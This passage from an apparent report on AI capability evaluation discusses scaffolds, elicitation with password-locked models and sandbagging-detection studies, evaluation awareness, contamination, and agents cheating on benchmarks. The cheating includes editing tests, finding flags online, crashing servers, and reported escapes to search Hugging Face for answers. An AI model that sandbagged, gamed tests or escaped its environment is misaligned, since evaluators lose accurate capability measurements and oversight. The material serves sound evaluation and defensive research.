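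In that study, an agent is a model together with its scaffold. A model that ranks first with one scaffold and last with another counts as two agents, and the selected tasks may rank both correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that a model keeps its rank when the scaffold changes.

Evidence on that question is mixed. Hardy and colleagues measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on the website tasks of Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The lower figure is very uncertain, with an interval from nearly 0 to 0.58. On Starace's harder questions, a different model led with each scaffold after the defective runs were removed: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. The margins were small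 enough that chance could explain them.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to use a common scaffold for all models or the best scaffolds available. A common scaffold makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models instead of to the engineers who built the software around them, and it keeps results comparable over several years. Pimpale and colleagues note that forecasts based on the best public scaffolds follow the real frontier more closely, but that the scaffold then changes at almost every data point.

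The argument for giving each model its own scaffold is that a shared one can favor some models over others. On Starace's harder questions, Sonnet leads Haiku by 24 points when both use planner-actor-rater and by 47 when both use planner-then-executor, and neither figure is the true difference between the models.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's time horizons miss much of the recent progress in real work, because that progress came from Claude Code and Codex and METR tests every model in a weaker scaffold of its own. A reply from METR's side pointed out that METR had tested both products.

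METR's results are a good answer for its own tasks. But METR's agents work alone, so the results don't settle how much the products help in ordinary work, where a person often checks on the agent and corrects it. METR also says that its versions of the two products were still rough, and that extra prompting against giving up early might improve them moderately. It uses different scaffolds for different models, measuring Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. In preliminary tests, each model seemed to do better with the scaffold METR used for it.

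Much of the disagreement disappears once the evaluator says what she is measuring. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing several scaffolds if the claim is about a model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system if the claim is about a product. An evaluator with enough resources should report results from both a common setup and the best setup she found for each model. A large difference between the two would indicate that the ranking depends on the scaffold.

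If she tunes each model separately, she also has to put the same effort into each. With the standard error from the earlier example, trying ten prompts on one model and two on another gives the first an advantage of about 5 points on the tuning items by chance alone. Testing on unseen items removes that advantage, but not any real improvement from the extra tuning.

Published scores rarely meet this standard. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that developers' own scores were typically 2 to 4 points higher than those from the best open scaffolds with models of the same generation, and attributed the difference to scaffold choices. It also found that simple scaffolds with well-designed tools did nearly as well as elaborate ones, so the difference doesn't necessarily come from having more features.

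### How far published tests lag behind the best models

Even a well-chosen scaffold can't make an old model representative of current ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers, 4,766 of them with machine-readable full text. A language model extracted the details, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

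The "publication elicitation gap" compares the strongest model in a paper with the strongest model available to the public at the time of the test. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how much better the paper's model could have done with better prompts or tools. Both models' scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't include their test dates, so the researchers usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers with stated dates may have been done more carefully in other ways, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole literature. The gap was above zero under every assumption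 the researchers tried, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

A test of an older model can be accurate about that model, but the result may not hold for AI in general. About half of the abstracts generalized in this way. The audit didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so it doesn't show how many of the conclusions would change.

The audit also shows that readers can rarely judge the elicitation for themselves. Of the papers with readable text, 72% described their prompting strategy. Only 21% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode reported whether the mode was on, and fewer than 6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model.

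## Testing for ability that prompting does not reveal

Even with a current model, good tools and carefully tuned prompts, an evaluator may score the model too low because it has an ability that none of her prompts brings out. This can happen for three main reasons, which require different tests.

### Why an ability stays hidden

Training may never have taught the model to use the ability in the form the test requires. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so a model may answer as a typical writer would and not as well as it can. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Other users got better answers, so the models were able to produce them.

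Safety training may also suppress the ability, most plainly when the model refuses to answer, and refusals can change a test's conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test with 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. The model got 38 right, or 63%, which is below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success raises the score to 90%, which means there were 16 such answers. The model would have reached the warning level if it had answered 10 of those 16 questions correctly. It probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the 16 were much harder.

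Finally, the model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Unlike a refusal, which is usually visible in the transcript, a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an unintentional mistake.

Evaluators have two main ways to look for hidden ability. They can test a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Or they can fine-tune the model on a few correct demonstrations of the task and test it again.

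| Why the ability is hidden | Helpful-only version | Fine-tuning on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Training never taught the model to use it in this form | Little change, because refusals weren't the problem | The score often rises after a few demonstrations |
| Safety training suppresses it | The score rises if the model was refusing | The score usually rises |
| The model underperforms deliberately | The score may not change | The score may rise, but this doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging |

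Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models on one successful game of tic-tac-toe. Most then scored close to 100%, but their computer opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the moves they had seen. A single chemistry answer can't teach a model much chemistry, so if training on one raises the score on other chemistry questions by 30 points, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Evaluators should therefore use few demonstrations and test on different items.

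The distinction between hidden and new ability matters less if users can fine-tune the model themselves. An evaluator then needs to know how little training it takes to make the model dangerous, whether that training reveals an existing ability or adds a new one.

### Models with a password

Nobody knows how much ability prompting fails to reveal in an ordinary model, so it is impossible to say how much of it a method has recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding a model's ability. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured the model's performance with the password, then tried to get the same performance without it.

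The result of such an experiment is the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers:

share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If the model scores 20% when locked, 65% after elicitation and 80% with the password, elicitation recovered 45 of the 60 percentage points lost to locking, or 75%. Dividing 65 by 80 would give 81%, but that counts the 20 points the locked model already had as recovered.

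The share is imprecise when the lock hides little ability. With 100 items, chance alone gives the elicited score in this example a margin of error of about 9 points, which is about 16 percentage points in the share. If the lock hid 13 points instead of 60, the same margin would be about 70 percentage points in the share.

The 2024 study used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

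The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model learned to outperform that model but often stayed far below its own score with the password, no matter how many answers they added.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the locked model's ability to program and to explain faults in code, but it worked much less well in mathematics, where the model rarely found a correct solution to reward. One of their methods collected 640 answers per round, so if a model gets one answer in 1,000 right, more than half of the rounds contain no correct answer.

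### The Elicitation Game

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a more resistant kind. They called the second kind circuit-broken because training had disrupted the internal activity behind the ability whenever the password was missing.

Prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability on code generation. An evaluator who had checked her prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that they worked, then badly underestimated the circuit-broken models' coding ability. This may be because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program needs many correct steps in a row. Evaluators need to check an elicitation method on the type of task they plan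 to test.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model again, this time with multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the password. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer. Light fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights, and full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

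| Model | Prefilling | Five solved examples in the prompt | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57 | 58 | 39 | 28 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50 | 51 | 21 | 18 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61 | 27 | 55 | 58 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25 | 28 | 34 | 29 |

In this study, simple prompts did much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models. This may be because the study fine-tuned on small numbers of demonstrations, such as four and sixteen, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points across five trials, so a single run that shows no improvement is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

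Prompting was no more dependable on ordinary models that had been told to underperform. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Evaluators should therefore try several methods, then run the best one on unseen items.

Niyigaba and colleagues also developed a method for evaluators with access to a model's weights. They compared the model's internal activity under honest and sandbagging instructions, found the components whose connections weakened most, and retrained only those. The method scored about 52% on both password-locked models, with a standard deviation below 2 points. On those models, it scored higher and varied less than ordinary fine-tuning, but it did no better than the best prompts.

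### The UK institute's sandbagging game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that an ability was hidden, but outside testers usually don't know this. Taylor and colleagues therefore had one team build five models and another team work out which of them were sandbagging. Two models underperformed deliberately, Cedar on a wide range of tests and Oak only on computer-security challenges. The other three did not sandbag, although some had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

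The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one fit for release. Some prompts misled them by raising the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

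They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models. This led them to identify Cedar and clear one of the honest models, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak. They therefore finished with two out of five correct, slightly worse than guessing would have done on average.

Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at identifying sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test brought both sandbagging models at least up to their scores with the password. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, so the researchers did it afterward. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points and the password raised it by only 13, for a recovered share of about 270%. A share above 100% means that the training taught the model something new or that the password hadn't unlocked everything. It may also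 partly reflect luck, because the team saved the model at several stages of training and kept the version that scored best on the test.

Two other kinds of training worked less well:

- **Training on a different test.** A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points. No demonstration from another test did much for Oak, which was sandbagging only on those challenges.
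- **Training against refusals.** Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved, and most scores got worse.

Honest models sometimes improved after fine-tuning too, in one case by 10 points on science questions. A higher score therefore shows that the first score was too low, but not that the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, without first proving that it exists. An evaluator measuring capability needs only the higher score, but anyone deciding whether to trust the model would still want to know why the first score was lower.

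The study had only two sandbagging models in its final game, both built from Llama 3.3 70B, and its tests had clear right answers, so it doesn't reliably estimate how often evaluators would catch a sandbagging model.

### When elicitation puts a limit on what a model will do

Redwood Research describes two ways an evaluator can conclude that a model won't do better in use than it did in the test. Each depends on its own assumptions, and both require more than a higher score.

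An evaluator who only prompts a helpful-only model has to assume that:

- she has listed all the plausible causes of underperformance;
- helpful-only training has removed most of them;
- the remaining causes, such as sandbagging on a few important tasks, are unlikely.

An evaluator who fine-tunes the model on the task has to assume that:

- a model that underperforms on the test items would also underperform on the training items;
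- training penalizes underperformance;
- training then removes it.

Redwood Research gives sandbagging, aversion to harm, and imitation of humans as examples of why prompting may not reveal a model's ability. An experiment could find a cause missing from such a list, but no experiment can show that the list is complete.

Helpful-only training should remove habits that appear often during training. This probably includes aversion to harm, if the developer trains on some dangerous tasks. But if a model underperforms on only a few tasks, the habit may never appear during training. In Taylor and colleagues' study, training against refusals failed even on Cedar, which underperformed broadly. They note that such training had worked in earlier studies, which often used examples closer to the test. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model that doesn't refuse is performing as well as it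 can.

**The likelihood of sandbagging.** When Redwood Research wrote its analysis, it judged that models could barely reason about sandbagging. This no longer holds for the leading models. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Redwood Research also suggests checking whether scores follow the trend of earlier models and look normal across subjects. These checks could expose clumsy sandbagging, but Cedar's results looked normal even to investigators who were looking for sandbagging.

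**Training items that resemble the test items.** Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model is sandbagging on just one. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, and training on the other tasks may not stop the sandbagging. In one real case, a model called Oak kept sandbagging after it was trained on other tasks. The evaluator can reduce this risk by training the model on demonstrations of every kind of task the claim covers, while still testing it on separate items.

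**A training signal that penalizes underperformance.** Demonstrations have to be at least as good as the model's best work, or the model can imitate them and still hide some of its ability. People can often meet this standard by spending a week demonstrating a task that an agent does in five minutes. But nobody could have written demonstrations for the previously unsolved mathematics problems that OpenAI's model solved in October 2026.

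Human demonstrations can also teach a model a worse way of working. Redwood Research notes that agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did on one set of research-engineering tasks. A model that learned to work like the people might do worse. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from a different model could disrupt a reasoning model's thinking.

The password experiments provide fairly good evidence that training on good demonstrations removes underperformance. The evidence that reinforcement learning does so is weaker. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, then tried to restore the ability with reinforcement learning. The models resisted this in biosecurity and AI-research tasks while still doing well on related ones. An unchanged score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence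 that the ability is missing. Redwood Research suggests having people propose promising strategies and check that the model tries them.

Training can also leave a rare failure that an average score hides. If training restores full performance on 99 of 100 tasks, the average looks almost fully restored, but the remaining task may be the one that matters for safety.

When a task has good demonstrations, fine-tuning can support a fairly strong claim about what the model can do. Redwood Research would also allow a safety margin for ability that elicitation missed. Without good demonstrations, most of the assumptions behind that claim are hard to defend, and the score is better treated as a lower bound. OpenAI describes its own capability scores for GPT-6 Astra as lower bounds.

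### Whether built-in hiding is a fair test

Researchers built all these models to hide an ability, and an ability that becomes hidden during ordinary training may behave differently. Greenblatt and colleagues list several possible differences. Natural hiding could depend on the context in more complicated ways than a simple password rule does. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to bring back. A naturally sandbagging model might produce even fewer good answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

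Redwood Research replies that the exact mechanism may not matter much. If a model performs badly because of reasoning such as "I should do poorly on this test", training only has to remove that reasoning, which is a small change. Results from several kinds of hidden ability would make the argument more convincing.

The results so far support it only in part. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the password already in place. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had learned the password later. *The Elicitation Game* changed only how the researchers hid the ability, which was enough to defeat prompting on code generation but not fine-tuning. The mechanism therefore affects how much work elicitation takes and which methods succeed, even if fine-tuning with enough good demonstrations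 often works.

A natural sandbagger could be easier or harder to deal with than Cedar. Taylor and colleagues point out that it might have to reason about when to underperform, which could leave traces in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to elicitation attempts, unlike a model with a fixed password.

Password experiments also can't test for abilities that nobody has seen, because researchers have to measure the unlocked score first. The recovered share is not a reliable correction factor, because a method that recovered 75% from a password-locked model may recover much more or less from another model. These experiments are better at ruling methods out. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers hid on purpose, an evaluator has little reason to rely on it to find unknown ones.

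### Sandbagging in current models

The drop in GPT-6 Astra's WMDP score shows that the model can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so without instruction. It also shows how much sandbagging could distort a result, since 16 points is larger than many differences between successive models. OpenAI also concluded from its tests that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by the model.

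In a September 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging if it occurred. A monitor that catches 5% of cases could easily miss regular sandbagging that one catching 90% would probably notice.

Neither result shows that deliberate underperformance has lowered the published scores of current models. Much better evidence supports ordinary causes, such as refusals and small token budgets. An evaluator should fix those first, and fine-tune the model when a low score would support an important safety decision.

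### Models that recognize a test

Sandbagging is most useful to a model that can tell when it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without changing its behavior.

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the lower of these two settings. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behavior in these tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days to test the model.

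The rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on the tasks. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks were probably harder to recognize as a test because they came from real work. All of these figures miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

Other researchers measure recognition by showing models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asking which is which. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with open models and scored each by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819 from an earlier study. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. Training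 to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Reasoning modes made no reliable difference. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model such as GPT-6 Astra would do.

None of these studies shows how much evaluation awareness changes a capability score. A model that recognizes a test might hold back, try harder or behave the same. An evaluator can roughly check the effect by comparing runs with and without signs of awareness. Suppose 40% of runs show signs of awareness, and the model scores 60% on those and 70% on the rest, for an overall score of 66%. If awareness caused the whole difference, the overall score is 4 points too low. But the aware runs may have involved harder or more artificial tasks, in which case awareness may have had no effect.

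In a similar comparison on its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehavior flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had expressed awareness, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

A better experiment would give the model the same problems in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary work, and assign the forms at random. The evaluator first has to know which version models recognize as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides open software for measuring this, both for individual models and for individual benchmarks. If the two forms are equally difficult and the model does better on the one that looks like ordinary work, its score on the original benchmark probably understates its ability.

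## Checking for scores that are too high

If a model does better on a task when it looks like a benchmark, its score may overstate what it can do in ordinary work. The cause may be lenient grading, prompts tuned to the test items, what the model learned in training, or what it does during the test.

| Cause | What happens | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data included test items or close copies of them. | The score falls on equally hard items that the model can't have seen. |
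| Training on similar tasks | The developer trained the model on tasks built much like the test's. | The score holds on new items of the same kind but falls on work in a different form. |
| Cheating | The model finds the answer during the run or defeats the check. | The run record shows the search or the altered check, and the score falls once the evaluator closes the loophole. |

A solution posted online can cause both contamination, if a model memorizes it during training, and cheating, if an agent finds it during the test. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can look up answers even to items that appeared after the model's release.

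### Comparing old items with new ones

To test for contamination, an evaluator compares a model's score on public items with its score on items written after the developer collected the training data, items that were never published, or reworded versions of the public items.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports one large drop. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Old vulnerabilities often have public write-ups, so memory may explain part of the 61-point difference. But the new items may also be harder, and a score of 100% can't show how easily the model solved the old ones. The 39% is the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar flaws, but the 61 points don't measure contamination.

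A second model can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an older model finished training before anyone published either set of items:

| | Public items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Older model | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The older model can't have memorized any of the items, so its drop comes from difficulty or chance. Subtracting that drop from the tested model's drop leaves 8 points for contamination. However, a given increase in difficulty lowers a score by fewer points when the score is near 100%. On the log-odds scale of item response theory, the increase that lowered the older model's score from 60% to 48% would lower the tested model's from 85% to about 78%, leaving 13 points for contamination. With 200 items in each set, either estimate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the evaluator needs more items before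 she can say much about contamination.

People who build a benchmark can avoid most of this problem by writing all the questions at once, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance. The private half stays private only if the companies that run the tested models don't train on the questions they receive.

Rewording keeps the difficulty roughly constant too, but it can miss contamination. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that test sets often leak into training data as close paraphrases. A model that has seen several paraphrases of a question may do just as well on the evaluator's version, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out contamination. Careless rewording can also lower the score of an uncontaminated model by making a question ambiguous. The evaluator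 can check for this by having people solve both versions.

### Training on tasks like the test

A developer can also raise a score without any test item leaking. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for reinforcement learning, because a program can reward the model for each success. They mention that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. They add that training for a test can make a model less useful. For example, a model that always guesses gains marks on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor needs to know when it is unsure.

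Fresh items in the same format won't show whether a model's gains carry over to other work. Suppose a new version of a model scores 80% on a software benchmark, up from 60%, and improves just as much on fresh items, but improves only from 50% to 54% on repairs that a company needs for its own code. The benchmark score may be accurate for tasks of its kind but a poor guide to the company's work.

Narrow training is one possible explanation, but the company's repairs may also need skills that the benchmark never tested. To check, the evaluator can compare the model with others. If other models that gained 20 points on the benchmark also gained 15 on the company's repairs, narrow training becomes more likely.

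### Cheating in CAISI's agent tests

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (November 2025), Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its old run records. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. The model doesn't have to break a stated rule or intend to deceive anyone.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
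|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the score inflation.

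People checked every successful case, but the search may have missed some, so the percentages are minimums. The percentages also average over models that behaved very differently. CAISI found code that fit only the tests in five of the 498 tasks o4-mini attempted (1%), and found no such cases for the other four models.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none succeeded. Some edited the tests on SWE-benchVerified, but the scoring program restored the originals before grading. These attempts don't raise scores, but they show what a model might exploit in a test with weaker protection.

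### Higher rates in later tests

CAISI's examples come from models that are now more than a year old. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 newer and older models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. About 15% of these runs passed by cheating, compared with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench. The models, test conditions and review methods all differed, so this comparison doesn't show how fast cheating has increased.

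The other two prompts told the models not to cheat. The stricter one listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Evaluators therefore still need to close the loopholes, even when the prompt forbids cheating.

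Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models tested cheated on cyber tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that they admitted it was wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed restrictions on the test environment. Blocking web searches could therefore lower one developer's scores much more than another's.

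An agent may also leave the test environment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### What Gray Swan's rates mean

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's was 8.0%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

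These rates don't measure how often the models cheat on ordinary benchmarks. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, whereas an ordinary benchmark may offer few chances to cheat, or an especially easy one. The tracker also counts behavior that wouldn't raise a benchmark score. For example, Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using.

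An evaluator therefore can't subtract 62.8% from Gemini 3.8 Flash's other scores, or assume that GPT-6.2 Astra's are almost free of cheating. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. On a benchmark that resembles that one scenario, the agent would cheat far more often than 0.8% of the time. The tracker is more useful for deciding which models' run records to check most closely.

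In experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% cheated when they knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier work to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Evaluators should therefore keep runs from sharing notes or files unless teamwork is part of the test.

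### Rescoring after a leak

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but copies the answers to eight of those 60 from a file left on the test machine. The evaluator can count the other 52 as real passes, but can't assume the agent would have failed all eight without the file.

| What she does with the eight tasks | Score | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 52% | The agent would have failed all eight. |
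| Leaves them out | 57% (52 of 92) | It would have solved them as often as the others. |
| Counts them as passes | 60% | It would have solved all eight. |
| Closes the leak and reruns them, and three pass | 55% | The rerun is equivalent to an honest first attempt. |

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cheated runs if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. Both approaches avoid rewarding cheating. However, as with incidental failures, rerunning those attempts gives the best estimate, and 60% is the cautious figure for judging danger.

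Rerunning only the eight tasks can still give too high a score. An agent may look for a leaked answer only after its own solution has failed, in which case the rerun gives it a second attempt that it didn't get on the other tasks. The evaluator should close the leak and run all 100 tasks again if she can afford it.

Leaked answers inflate scores more when the evaluator counts the best of several attempts. If an agent finds a leaked answer in 1% of runs, it has about a 10% chance of finding it at least once in ten runs.

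Closing a leak can also take away tools the agent needs for its task. CAISI's *Background* cites a Scale AI finding that blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Some of that drop could come from losing legitimate uses of the site. In its own tests, CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software. It therefore took its coding tests offline but let agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

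CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. The old CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the files they received, although CAISI considered it fair to download the target's source code. The prompt also didn't require agents to use the intended flaw. Under the new prompt, agents may download the code, and crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

### Reviewing run records

Evaluators can catch cheating only if the record includes the full instructions, the agent's actions, the results of those actions and the final grade. Since people can't read every record from a large test, they often use a language model to choose which ones to read.

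CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three model reviewers each receive the run record, the grade, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. The reviewers point to the relevant messages and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed the successful ones before they were reported. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped considerably, because flags can be hidden in many ways and the reviewers had mistaken some honest solutions for cheating.

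*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by British and American government evaluators and other researchers, recommends reading some records by hand first. Successful runs with very few steps deserve particular attention. What the evaluator learns helps her write the instructions for the automatic reviewer.

She then has to measure the reviewer's precision, which is the share of flagged runs that involved cheating, and its recall, which is the share of cheated runs that it flagged. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involved cheating, and the reviewer flags 90% of these and 2% of the honest runs. It flags 27 cheated runs and about 199 honest ones, so its precision is only 12%. People still have to read about 226 records, but that is much less work than reading 10,000.

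Misses are harder to measure because they are in records nobody planned to read. If the reviewer reads 300 random unflagged runs and finds no cheating, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still involve it. That is about 98 runs, more than three times as many as she had already found. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching more broadly for rare behavior, for instance by flagging every use of the internet and having people check the results.

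Another way to detect cheating is to plant loopholes that a program can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such loopholes to command-line tasks, so that cheating can be detected without a human or model judge. An evaluator could use runs on these tasks to test her reviewer, though the reviewer may be worse at spotting cheats that nobody anticipated.

Validating a reviewer is much like validating an LLM judge, but Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers passes, failures, uncertain cases and unflagged runs instead of a purely random one. The evaluator has to repeat the validation if she changes the reviewing model. In their worked example, a reviewer sorted refusals into four categories with 99% accuracy on 400 samples. But refusals are fairly easy to recognize, so the reviewer may not detect subtle cheating as well.

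Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, tested reviewers on a different problem, finding faulty tasks in the 50-task τ-bench Airline benchmark. They found 25 by hand and compared other reviewers' results with theirs:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
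| Human reviewers at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed few of the 25 tasks but flagged many others. The two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be matters of judgment.

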